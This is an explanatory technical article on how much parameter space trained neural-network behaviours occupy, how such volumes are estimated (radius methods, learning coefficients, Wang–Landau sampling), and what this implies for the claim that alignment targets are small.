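# How much of parameter space trained behaviors occupy, and what that says about how hard alignment targets are to hit

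## What does it mean for a behavior to take up volume in parameter space?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Some parameters multiply the signals passing through the network (the weights) and others add to them (the biases). One complete list of parameter values is a point in *parameter space*, which has one dimension for each parameter. Because the parameters determine what the network outputs for every input, any behavior corresponds to the region made up of all the points where the network behaves that way. The volume of a behavior is the size of its region.

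Volume in parameter space comes up in AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that act as their developers intend, because of an argument that alignment is a small target. According to this argument, fluent language and arithmetic are useful for almost any purpose, so a great many parameter settings must have them. Honesty, or one particular set of values, is a specific way of using those abilities, so only a few settings can have it. Training that reaches the large region would then usually miss the small one inside it. The strength of this argument depends a lot on what "large" and "small" mean.

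### Training and the random start

Developers start by setting a network's parameters to random numbers, usually drawn from a Gaussian (bell curve) or uniform distribution. They then adjust the parameters using training data, a collection of examples of what the network should do. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from those in the examples. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. For a language model, the first and longest stage is pretraining, in which the examples are ordinary text and the loss is high when the model assigns low probability to the word that came next. Developers then usually train the model further on smaller sets of examples that show how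 it should behave.

Modern networks often have far more parameters than they need to fit their training data, so many different parameter settings reach a low loss. Networks with these settings behave about the same on the training examples but can behave differently on other inputs. An intention such as "be honest even when nobody can check" is mostly about those other inputs.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) introduced the term *parameter-function map* for the mapping from each parameter setting to the network's behavior, meaning the function it computes with that setting. Many settings lead to the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others.

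### Volume as a probability

Ordinary volume, which is length times width times height extended to more dimensions, is a poor measure here because parameter space has no edges and some regions have infinite volume. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) encountered this problem in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A few pixels were blank in every test image, so the weights attached to them could take any value without changing the network's behavior on the test.

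The usual remedy is to measure with the *initialization measure*, the probability distribution that supplies the random numbers before training. The volume of a behavior $B$ is then the probability that a freshly initialized, untrained network already has it:

$$V(B) = \Pr_{\theta \sim \mu}\left[\text{the network with parameters } \theta \text{ has behavior } B\right]$$

where $\mu$ is the initialization measure. The idea is easiest to see when every parameter can only be +1 or −1, as in the networks that Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied. With $N$ such parameters there are exactly $2^N$ networks, and the volume of a behavior is the number of them that have it, divided by $2^N$.

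For realistic networks these probabilities are too small to write out. Scherlis and Belrose estimated that random initialization has about a one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of landing in the region around Pythia 31M, a very small language model by current standards, where predictions stay almost the same. Researchers therefore work with the negative logarithm of the probability, which is measured in bits when the base is 2. A behavior with probability 1/8 corresponds to 3 bits, and the Pythia figure to about 1.2 billion bits. Each additional bit doubles the expected number of random draws needed to find the behavior. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, which will be useful when one behavior is added to another.

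### A network small enough to work out by hand

A single threshold unit with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1, computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ and outputs 1 if the result is above zero and 0 otherwise. There are four possible input pairs, so there are $2^4 = 16$ Boolean (true-or-false) functions of the inputs. If we draw the two weights and the bias independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, how often does each function appear?

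The unit's outputs for the four input pairs depend only on the signs of $b$, $w_1+b$, $w_2+b$ and $w_1+w_2+b$. Each expression is zero on a plane through the origin of the three-dimensional parameter space, and the four planes cut the space into 14 wedges, one for each function the unit can compute. Independent Gaussians of equal variance have the same density in every direction, so the probability of a wedge is the fraction of a sphere around the origin that it covers.

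The unit computes OR (output 1 if at least one input is 1) when $b<0$, $w_1+b>0$ and $w_2+b>0$, which together imply the fourth condition. The planes bounding these three conditions mark out a triangle on the sphere with angles of 45°, 45° and 120°. A spherical triangle's area is proportional to its excess, the amount by which its angles add up to more than 180°, and the whole sphere counts as 720°. The excess here is 30°, so OR has probability 30/720, or 1/24. The triangle for AND (output 1 only if both inputs are 1) has an excess of about 10.5°. The same method gives the other functions' probabilities.

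| Function | Probability of each | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0; always 1 | 27.7% | 1.85 |
| Copy one input, or its opposite (four functions) | 4.8% | 4.38 |
| OR and its opposite | 4.2% | 4.58 |
| "This input but not that one", or its opposite (four functions) | 3.5% | 4.82 |
| AND and its opposite | 1.5% | 6.10 |
| XOR and its opposite | 0 | infinite |

XOR outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. Computing it requires $w_1+b$ and $w_2+b$ to be above zero, and $b$ and $w_1+w_2+b$ to be at or below zero. The first two would then have a sum above zero, and the last two a sum at or below zero. But both sums equal $w_1+w_2+2b$, so no setting of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ computes XOR.

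The zero for XOR comes from this architecture. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, show that a network with $n$ inputs can compute every Boolean function of them once it has a hidden layer of $2^{n-1}$ units. For two inputs, two hidden units are enough. The other numbers in the table also depend on the setup, so a volume means very little unless the setup is stated with it. If the inputs are −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, each constant function drops to 10.8%, the same as copying an input, and AND triples to 4.4%, the same as OR. Giving the bias a much larger variance than the weights pushes each constant function toward 50%, as Mingard and colleagues point out. Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, note that their own log-probability measure depends heavily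 on the choice of distribution over candidate models, even if the task stays the same.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

The table lists each function's *total volume*, which includes all settings that compute it, anywhere in parameter space. Nobody can measure this directly for a large network, because randomly drawn settings would essentially never produce the behavior.

Scherlis and Belrose estimated a *local volume* for Pythia, which is the size of the region around one particular trained network within which behavior stays inside a set tolerance. They count only points that can be reached from the trained network in a straight line without exceeding the tolerance. The result depends on how the tolerance is defined. In their loose version, a point qualifies if its loss on a dataset is low. In their strict version, it qualifies only if its output probabilities stay close to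 those of the trained network, which for Pythia meant an average difference below 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Local volume can be much smaller than the total volume of all networks with the same behavior. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections gives a new point that computes exactly the same function, so a layer of 40 hidden units alone produces up to $40!$ copies, about $8 \times 10^{47}$, and a local measurement generally includes only one of them.

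*Solution density* uses a different yardstick altogether. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, start from a model that has already gone through pretraining, add a little Gaussian noise to all its parameters, and ask how often the result scores better on some task by at least a margin $m$:

$$\delta(m) = \Pr_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\left[s(\theta+\epsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\right]$$

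Here $\theta$ is the pretrained setting, $s$ is the task score and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, which is 0.001 in their density measurements. They find that improvements are common around large pretrained models, but remark that the chance of guessing, from scratch, a billion parameters that behave like ChatGPT must be astronomically small. These statements are compatible because the improvements are in a tiny neighborhood that pretraining has already found, while a guess from scratch could land anywhere in the whole space.

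Another quantity is the *probability that training produces the behavior*, over random starts and random orderings of the data. Developers want to know this probability, and it can differ greatly from the volume. AND takes up 1.5% of the toy unit's parameter space. But if we replace the hard threshold with a smooth one, so that gradient descent can work, and train the unit on all four rows of the AND table, it ends up computing AND from practically any start. Inferring training outcomes from volumes therefore requires a further assumption. Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that gradient descent samples the zero-error region close to uniformly, and they label this an informal assumption. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the set of starting points from which training leads to a given behavior, which would give almost exactly the training probability, but they leave this for future work.

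### Competence, disposition and the conditional share

The claim under test is that competences take up a large volume of parameter space and dispositions a small one. A *competence* is an ability that many different goals could use, such as fluent language or arithmetic. A *disposition* is a tendency to use abilities in a particular way, such as telling the truth or refusing harmful requests. The *alignment target* is the set of networks with the dispositions their developers intend, including in situations nobody tested.

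Dispositions and skills are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) divides 26 benchmarks into 17 "tasks", which test knowledge and reasoning, and 9 "behaviors". The behaviors include answering in a given language or persona, which look like dispositions, and a letter cipher, which many people would call a skill.

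Part of the claim is true by definition. Networks that are both fluent and honest are a subset of fluent networks, so they cannot take up more volume. The same is true of networks that are both fluent and deceptive, so the inequality gives no reason to expect deception over honesty.

Leaving competence out of the comparison doesn't help. A network that outputs random characters never gives anyone usable instructions for building a weapon. If "does not assist with weapons" counts as a disposition by itself, nearly every random setting of the parameters has it, and it takes up vastly more volume than fluency.

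The informative quantity is the *conditional share*: among the networks that fit the training data, the fraction by volume that also has the property of interest. Fitting the data plays the part of the competence. If $F$ is the set of networks that fit and $D$ the set with the disposition, then

$$V(F \cap D) = V(F) \times \Pr(D \mid F)$$

and the conditional share is the last factor. In bits, the cost of a competent network with the disposition is the cost of the competence plus an extra cost for the disposition, and only the extra cost bears on the claim. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, use a quantity of this form, with good performance on new data as the property. Their measure is the negative logarithm of the fraction of hypotheses that generalize well among those that fit the training set.

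Suppose the toy unit's training data have two examples: output 0 when both inputs are 0, and output 1 when both are 1. Four functions fit these examples, and together they occupy 15.2% of the parameter space, or 2.72 bits. They differ only when exactly one input is 1, which the data don't cover. If the developer wants a cautious unit that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, the target is AND, whose conditional share is 9.6%, or another 3.38 bits. Copying the first input and copying the second each have a share of 31.5%, and OR has 27.4%. Adding one training example (first input 1, second 0, output 0) raises AND's share to 23.4%, so the conditional share depends on the training set as well as the disposition.

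Measuring a behavior's volume also requires a test that specifies which situations count and how to score the answers. Without one, there is no defined region to measure. Pakman and colleagues argue that volume, as a basic explanation of why networks generalize, is "either tautological or ill-defined", partly because generalizing well depends on which new inputs one evaluates and not just on the training set. Honesty has the same problem, probably in a worse form.

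### Broad is not the same as loose

A behavior is *broad* if it covers many inputs, such as replying in French to every message, and *narrow* if it covers few, such as giving a particular reply to one secret password. Each input a behavior covers is a condition that the parameters have to meet, so extending the behavior to more inputs can shrink the region of parameter space it occupies but never enlarge it.

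Separately, behaviors differ in how *tightly* they are specified, meaning how much room they leave on each input they cover. "Reply in French" is loose because countless replies would satisfy it, while "Reply with exactly this 40-digit number" is tight because only one would. In the toy unit, an output of 1 when both inputs are on has probability 50%. Also requiring the weighted sum for that input pair to lie between 0.9 and 1.1 reduces the probability to 3.9%. This tight condition on a single input pair is therefore slightly less probable than OR, which sets a loose condition on all four pairs.

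Neither distinction matches the one between competence and disposition. Arithmetic is tight because a sum has one right answer. Honesty is very broad but not tight, because there are usually many honest ways to answer a question. Knowing that one behavior is a competence and another is a disposition therefore doesn't tell us which takes up more volume.

Tightness also explains the most extreme version of the claim. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that the set of safe settings has measure zero, meaning no volume, and that a search would need exponentially many samples or training paths to be guaranteed to find it. But requiring perfect exactness can also reduce a competence to zero volume. If the toy unit's weighted sum must be exactly 1 on some input, the qualifying settings form a flat sheet with no thickness. Allowing any tolerance makes the volume positive again. Zero volume also doesn't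 by itself make a target unreachable, because gradient descent follows a slope and doesn't have to sample the whole space. When it fits a straight line to scattered data, it converges on the best line, which is a single point in parameter space and so has zero volume.

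## How is the volume around a trained network measured, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

Researchers measure local volume by starting at the trained network's parameters and working outward. For small networks, they can also estimate total volume using a method from statistical physics.

### Measuring a region by its radii

Huang, Emam and colleagues developed the basic method in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) to compare ordinary networks with ones they had deliberately trained to fail on new data. From the trained network's point in parameter space, they moved in a random direction until the loss exceeded their chosen tolerance of 0.1. The distance travelled is the radius $r$ of the low-loss region in that direction.

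To get from radii to a volume, imagine cutting the region into thin cones whose tips meet at the trained network. In two dimensions the cones are pie slices, and a slice's area is proportional to $r^2$. In three dimensions a cone's volume is proportional to $r^3$, and with $n$ parameters it is proportional to $r^n$. Averaging over all directions $u$ gives

$$V = \omega_n \, \mathbb{E}_u\left[r(u)^n\right]$$

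where $\omega_n$ is the volume of an $n$-dimensional ball of radius 1. Nobody can try every direction, so Huang and colleagues averaged over 3,000 random ones.

Because the volume depends on the radius raised to the power $n$, a small change in the radius changes the volume enormously. In a network with a million parameters, making the radius 1% longer in every direction multiplies the volume by $1.01^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about $10^{4321}$.

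The method follows straight lines out from the trained network, so it covers only a *star-shaped* part of the region and misses anything a straight line can't reach without first leaving the region. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) note in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that the volume of the star-shaped part always underestimates that of the full region, which is often infinite.

### Why the estimate comes out too small

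Even without bends, a few thousand directions are far too few to estimate the volume. For example, an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions might have radius 1 along 500 of its axes and radius 10 along the other 500. Its volume is the product of these radii times $\omega_n$, the volume of the unit ball, so it has the volume of $10^{500}$ unit balls.

A random direction $u$ has 1,000 components whose squares add up to 1. With so many components, about half of that total almost always falls on the short axes and half on the long ones. If $R_i$ is the radius along axis $i$, then the radius in direction $u$ satisfies

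$$\frac{1}{r^2} = \sum_i \frac{u_i^2}{R_i^2} \approx \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1^2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{10^2} = 0.505$$

This gives $r \approx 1.41$ and $r^{1000} \approx 10^{148}$. A typical sample is therefore too small by a factor of about $10^{352}$, because a path in a mixed direction leaves the region once it goes too far along the short axes.

The average over all directions is still exactly $10^{500}$, but nearly all of it comes from directions that lie almost entirely along the long axes, where the radius is about 7. Only about one random direction in $10^{350}$ is like that, so an estimate from 3,000 directions would typically be around $10^{180}$.

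The problem is hard to detect from the samples because they scatter by only about ten orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose state in an appendix that the standard deviation of the logarithm grows in proportion to $n$ for an ellipsoid. But the variance formula they start from implies growth in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so the problem is even harder to detect from the scatter than they suggest.

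Large overestimates are very unlikely. The estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so by Markov's inequality the chance that it exceeds the true volume by a factor of $10^m$ is at most one in $10^m$. Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat it as a lower bound. If two versions of the method give different estimates for the same region, the larger one is almost certainly more accurate.

### Stretching the directions and changing the yardstick

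Scherlis and Belrose changed the method in three ways. The first, called preconditioning, makes long directions more likely to be sampled. They multiply each random direction $u$ by a matrix $P$ that stretches it along the flatter axes, giving a vector $v = Pu$. They then measure the radius $r$ along $v$ and average $r^n/|v|^n$ instead of $r^n$. Dividing by $|v|^n$ corrects for favoring some directions. In the ellipsoid above, the ideal $P$ stretches the long axes ten times as much as the short ones, and every sample then gives exactly $10^{500}$.

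For a real network, the ideal stretch depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in every direction. The Hessian has $n^2$ entries, which is far too many for a large model. Scherlis and Belrose instead use a running average of the squared slope of the loss, which the training algorithm Adam already keeps for each parameter.

Scherlis and Belrose could compute the full Hessian for a digit classifier with 4,810 parameters, but using it to guide the choice of directions barely improved on plain random directions. Cruder versions that treated each parameter separately did much better. The full Hessian would be ideal if the region around this classifier were an ellipsoid, so the region probably has some other shape. They suggest that the directions that are flattest close to the network may differ slightly from the ones that extend furthest.

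The measurement uses the Gaussian initialization measure instead of ordinary volume, so a weight that has no effect on the test contributes a factor of at most 1.

Finally, they replaced the loss with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same measure of difference in output probabilities that they used for their strict tolerance. It is zero at the trained network and positive wherever the predictions differ, so the method works even if training stopped before the loss reached its minimum.

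### What the Pythia figure means

With these changes, Scherlis and Belrose got their figure of one in $10^{3.6 \times 10^8}$ for Pythia 31M. They measured KL divergence on 20 passages of text totaling 10,926 tokens (words or parts of words). The estimated probability dropped quickly early in training and then kept falling smoothly, which fits the idea that a network takes more information to describe as it learns.

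The estimate is roughly 39 bits for each of the model's 30.5 million parameters, but computers usually store a parameter in 16 or 32 bits. If the estimate were accurate, picking out a whole neighborhood of networks would take more information than writing down one of them exactly.

That is possible in principle, because the initialization measure, unlike a storage format, uses more bits for unusual weights. Under a Gaussian, a weight five standard deviations from zero takes 18 bits more than a weight at zero. But most of the discrepancy probably comes from the estimate being much too low. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, each with its own 256 input parameters. The test passages contain at most 10,926 different tokens, so at least 10 million parameters have no effect on the result and should need no bits. The other 20 million would then need almost 60 bits each.

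Storage precision also suggests a rough lower bound on the region's probability. If the predictions stay within tolerance when every weight is rounded to a 16-bit grid covering the range of initial values, the region has a probability of at least about $2^{-16}$ per parameter, or one in $10^{1.5 \times 10^8}$ overall. This bound is larger than the published estimate by a factor of about $10^{200{,}000{,}000}$.

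Loosening the tolerance wouldn't close the gap. Scherlis and Belrose found that the estimated volume grows roughly as the tolerance to the power $n/2$, so loosening it tenfold saves only 1.7 bits per parameter.

The radius method tends to produce an exponent of $n/2$, the value expected for a bowl that curves upward in every direction, even when some parameters don't matter. Suppose only 500 of 1,000 parameters affect behavior, and the cost function is the sum of their squares. Within any fixed outer boundary, the true volume shrinks as $c^{250}$, where $c$ is the tolerance. But the radius in a typical random direction is $\sqrt{2c}$, and the method raises it to the 1,000th power, so the estimate shrinks as $c^{500}$.

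### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics about models in which many parameter settings give the same function, focuses on this exponent. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient $\lambda$ by how the volume $V(c)$ of the region with loss within $c$ of a minimum shrinks as $c$ approaches zero:

$$V(c) \sim c^{\lambda}$$

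Some minima have an additional logarithmic factor. For a bowl that curves in all $n$ directions, $\lambda = n/2$. Each direction with no effect on the loss lowers $\lambda$ by $1/2$. With two parameters, the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ has $\lambda = 1$, while $w_1^2 w_2^4$, which is much flatter around its minimum, has $\lambda = 1/4$. $\lambda$ is also the number of extra bits it takes to halve a loss tolerance that is already small.

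The coefficient measures how fast a region's volume shrinks as the tolerance decreases, not how big the region is. Suppose that at tolerance $c$, one region has volume $c$ and another has volume $10^{-9}\sqrt{c}$. The second has the lower coefficient, but it is smaller at every tolerance above $10^{-18}$. Calculating a region's volume would require the exponent at every tolerance and the volume at one of them.

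Lau and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ by sampling. They draw parameter settings $w$ near the trained network $w^*$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\tau L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\tau$ controls how strongly the sampling favors low loss, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly it favors settings close to $w^*$. The estimate is then

$$\hat\lambda = \tau\left(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\right)$$

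This works because the excess loss of the sampled settings averages $\lambda/\tau$ if volume grows as $c^\lambda$ and $\gamma$ has little influence. Lau and colleagues draw the samples with a noisy version of gradient descent, in which each step moves the weights down the slope of the loss, pulls them back toward $w^*$ and adds random noise.

They checked the estimates on deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, because the exact coefficients for these networks are known. The estimates matched the exact values in networks with up to 100 million parameters. For ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, the exact value is unknown, so they could only compare estimates with each other.

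Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, applied the method to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. To check it independently, they rounded the weights to evenly spaced values and found the fewest values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over much of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated coefficient ($R^2$ of at least 0.98). But both quantities increase during training, so they would agree to some extent even if they had little else in common.

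The actual values are much harder to believe. Urdshals and colleagues obtained coefficients in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and they list this among the method's problems. By their formula, the largest model would need less than a millionth of a bit per weight. For Pythia 31M, the radius method's exponent of $n/2$ means that halving the tolerance requires 15 million more bits, while a coefficient in the hundreds means it requires only hundreds more. The two methods use different cost functions, but no one has shown that either gives the right exponent at this scale.

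The sampling settings could explain much of the low count. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a formula for a simple bowl, in which a direction with curvature $\mu$ adds

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\tau\mu}{\tau\mu+\gamma}$$

to the estimate. Urdshals and colleagues used $\tau = 30$ and $\gamma = 300$. With those values, a direction with curvature well below 10 adds almost nothing, even if the model does depend on it.

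Ji and colleagues found another problem in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. At standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near the trained network. When $\gamma$ was high enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the pull toward $w^*$ and held no information about the loss.

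Their solution was to change one component of the model at a time and keep only the samples that preserved the model's predictions. They did this for all 144 components at 154 points in training, on a task where the model has to close nested brackets correctly. When a component's average curvature changed, the effect of removing that component tended to change too, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so it is weaker evidence about individual components than a correlation of 0.51 would usually be.

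*Patterning* (2026) describes choosing training data to change the coefficient, on the theory that it determines which of several equally accurate solutions is favored. Other work fixes the distance from the trained network instead of the tolerance. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) uses *local entropy*, which measures how much of parameter space at that distance still fits the training data. Unlike the coefficient, local entropy is a kind of volume, but it covers only that one distance.

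### Counting small networks with Wang–Landau sampling

Physicists developed the Wang–Landau algorithm in 2001 to count the states of a physical system at each energy level. Pakman and colleagues use it to count networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. They sort the networks into bins by training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$, and estimate the number $g(A,Q)$ in each bin.

A smaller problem shows why simple random sampling isn't enough. Suppose we sort all settings of 100 such weights by how many of them are +1. The bin with fifty contains about $10^{29}$ settings and the bin with a hundred contains one, so random draws would almost never find the second bin. But if a random walk favored each setting in proportion to 1 divided by the size of its bin, it would visit all the bins equally often. The sizes are unknown at first, so the algorithm learns them as it goes:

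1. Set every $g$ to 1, choose a starting network, and set a multiplier $f$ to about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (usually three to nine in these experiments) and compute the new accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$.
3. Accept the change with probability $g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')$, or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise keep the old network.
4. Multiply $g$ for the current bin by $f$, which makes the walk less likely to return there, and add one to a tally of visits to that bin.
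5. When the tallies are nearly equal (for example, when the lowest is at least 80% of the average), reset them, replace $f$ with its square root, and continue.

Early rounds give rough sizes quickly, and later rounds refine them with smaller and smaller corrections. Pakman and colleagues stop once they have halved the logarithm of $f$ 17 times. To save time, they divide the accuracies into overlapping ranges, run a separate walk in each, and swap networks between neighboring walks.

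If the bins cover every possible network, their sizes must add up to $2^N$ for $N$ weights, which is enough to convert their relative sizes into total volumes. Pakman and colleagues didn't need total volumes, and looked only at networks with at most five training errors and test accuracies within a ten-point range. Within that range, the method shows how networks that fit the training data perfectly are distributed across test accuracies. The radius method can't measure this kind of conditional share.

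Wang–Landau sampling also avoids any choice of loss tolerance, because a network either gets an example right or it doesn't. However, every step requires running the network on all the training and test examples, and these experiments used networks with only about 76,000 to 152,000 weights and at most 600 training images. Equal tallies also don't prove that the counts are right. The algorithm provably converges in the long run, but a finite run can visit every bin equally often and still miss a cluster of networks that is hard to reach by flipping a few weights at a time.

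### Identical networks with different volumes

Local volume can also differ between two networks that behave identically. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying all the weights going into a layer of ReLUs by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing all the weights coming out by $\alpha$ doesn't change the network's outputs.

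Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this rescaling to show that common measures of flatness are unreliable. In a network with one weight in each of two layers, both equal to 1, adding 0.1 to the second weight changes the output by 10%. If we rescale the weights to 10 and 0.1, the network computes the same function, but adding 0.1 to the second weight now doubles the output. By choosing $\alpha$, we can make a network look as sharp as we like without changing the function it computes.

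Rescaling also multiplies the volume of any region by $\alpha^{n_1-n_2}$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of weights in the first and second layers. With 1,000 weights in the first layer and 100 in the second, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's makes a region about $10^{271}$ times as large. Dinh and colleagues use this to prove that the region around every minimum of such a network has infinite ordinary volume, provided neither layer's weights are all zero. Volume defined this way therefore can't distinguish a good minimum from a bad one.

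Fan and colleagues partly defend the radius method. They calculate that in a network with two parameters, the star-shaped region has the same area however the parameters are rescaled, and they leave open whether this is true more generally. Rescaling turns straight lines into straight lines, so it turns one star-shaped region into the other and, by Dinh and colleagues' formula, multiplies its volume by $\alpha^{n_1-n_2}$. The volume therefore stays the same when the layers are equal in size, as in the two-parameter network with one parameter in each layer, but changes when their sizes differ.

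The Gaussian measure makes every volume finite but doesn't solve this problem, because the region around a rescaled copy of a network generally has a different probability. Total volume avoids the problem because it includes all the copies. Fan and colleagues instead use filter normalization, which scales each random step to the size of the weights it changes. In effect, this measures each radius as a percentage of the weights' size, so rescaling the weights doesn't change it.

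### How reliable are comparisons?

Researchers who use local volumes mostly compare networks and don't rely on the absolute numbers. Fan and colleagues argue that such comparisons can be sound when the differences between regions are much larger than the errors. Their volumes were all smaller with 50 directions than with 500, but the trends were the same.

Finer details varied more with the measurement settings. Fan and colleagues fitted an exponent for how the largest measured radius shrinks as a digit classifier gets more training data. It was −0.18 in their main setup, −0.26 with a loss tolerance a tenth as large, and −0.09 without filter normalization. In a simpler task, separating points arranged in spirals, changing the tolerance could change which of two regions measured larger.

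The measured volume also depends on the test inputs. When Fan and colleagues measured a network's region on data it hadn't trained on, the region often disappeared because the trained network exceeded the tolerance. A volume measured on 20 passages of ordinary text is weak evidence of how a model behaves in situations those passages don't cover.

Nobody knows the true volume for large networks, so none of these estimates can be checked against it. Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that they don't know how accurate theirs are. They suggest a slower check that would run the sampler used for the learning coefficient at a series of settings, from one where the loss barely affects the sampling to one where it dominates, and add up the changes in volume between settings.

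A check like this would need to be extremely precise to help with dispositions. If one in a thousand competent networks has a certain disposition, specifying both the competence and the disposition takes only 10 more bits than specifying the competence alone. The Pythia estimate is probably wrong by hundreds of millions of bits, so subtracting one such estimate from another could reveal a 10-bit difference only if their errors canceled almost perfectly.

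## Which behaviors do randomly drawn networks favor?

If a network is small enough, we can estimate each function's total volume by drawing random weights many times and counting how often the network computes that function.

Valle Pérez and colleagues randomly drew parameters for a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs, and a single output of 0 or 1. The inputs have $2^7 = 128$ combinations, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. The network can compute almost all of them. If they were all equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly give ten billion different functions.

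In fact the same functions kept coming up. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew $10^{10}$ parameter settings from one distribution and $10^7$ from each of several others, then ranked the functions from most to least common. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, under which the function at rank $r$ has probability

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}$$

The most common function then has a probability of about 1%, the millionth about one in 89 million, and the last about $3 \times 10^{-41}$. The paper's estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude is based on these figures. Ten billion draws can directly show only the first ten or so orders of magnitude, and the rest is extrapolation. Switching between Gaussian and uniform distributions for the parameters made very little difference.

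### What the common functions look like

Valle Pérez and colleagues scored a function's complexity by listing its 128 outputs in order, as a string of zeros and ones, and measuring how well the string compresses. They used a version of the Lempel–Ziv algorithm, which reads the string from left to right and cuts it into "words", ending each word as soon as it differs from everything that came before. The score $K$ is the number of words, averaged over reading the string forward and backward, multiplied by $\log_2 128 = 7$. A constant function scores 7 by definition.

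The function that copies the last input produces the string 010101 and so on. This string splits into 0, then 1, then one long repetition, so it has three words and scores 21. A string with no pattern has about 20 words. All the high-probability functions had low scores, and other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

The scores are approximate. By the same method, copying the fourth input takes four words and scores 28. But a random network treats its inputs alike, so it is exactly as likely to copy the fourth as the last.

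For a larger test, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for a four-layer image classifier and recorded how it labeled 1,000 photographs. There were too many possible labelings to estimate how probable each was by counting repeats, so they calculated the probabilities with an approximation that treats the network as infinitely wide. Again, the simpler labelings were more probable.

### An upper limit on probability

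The pattern matches a general result that Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, had derived for systems ranging from RNA folding to financial models. For a network, it is

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

Here $P(f)$ is the probability that a random draw computes the function $f$, which is the function's total volume. $K(f)$ is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No general method can calculate that length, so researchers substitute a compression score. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network and the scoring method but not on $f$. Dingle and colleagues estimate $a$ by dividing the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible functions by the highest score among those functions. They set $b$ to 0 by default or fit it to a small sample.

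If the highest score in the seven-input network is 160 (a round number for illustration), then $a = 128/160 = 0.8$. With $b = 0$, the limits are as follows.

| Function | Score | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 7 | 1 in 49 |
| Copy the last input | 21 | 1 in 114,000 |
| A function with 12 words | 84 | 1 in $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ |
| The most complex functions | 160 | 1 in $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |

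Each extra word lowers the limit by a factor of 49. A different $b$ would multiply every limit by the same number, so their ratios would not change.

The proof uses the idea behind Morse code, which gives common letters short codes. A program can list every function the network can compute, along with its probability, and assign the shortest codes to the most probable functions. A function with probability $P$ then gets a code of about $-\log_2 P$ bits. This code and the program together describe the function, and the program is short because a network's architecture takes only a few lines to specify. A function with probability one in a thousand therefore has a description of about ten bits plus the fixed length of the program, so it can't be very complex.

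### Simple functions can still be rare

This argument guarantees that high-probability functions have short descriptions, but a function with a short description can still be improbable. For example, XOR is one of the simplest functions of two inputs, yet the single threshold unit never computes it. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) describes an abundance of simple but improbable outputs as a signature of simplicity bias.

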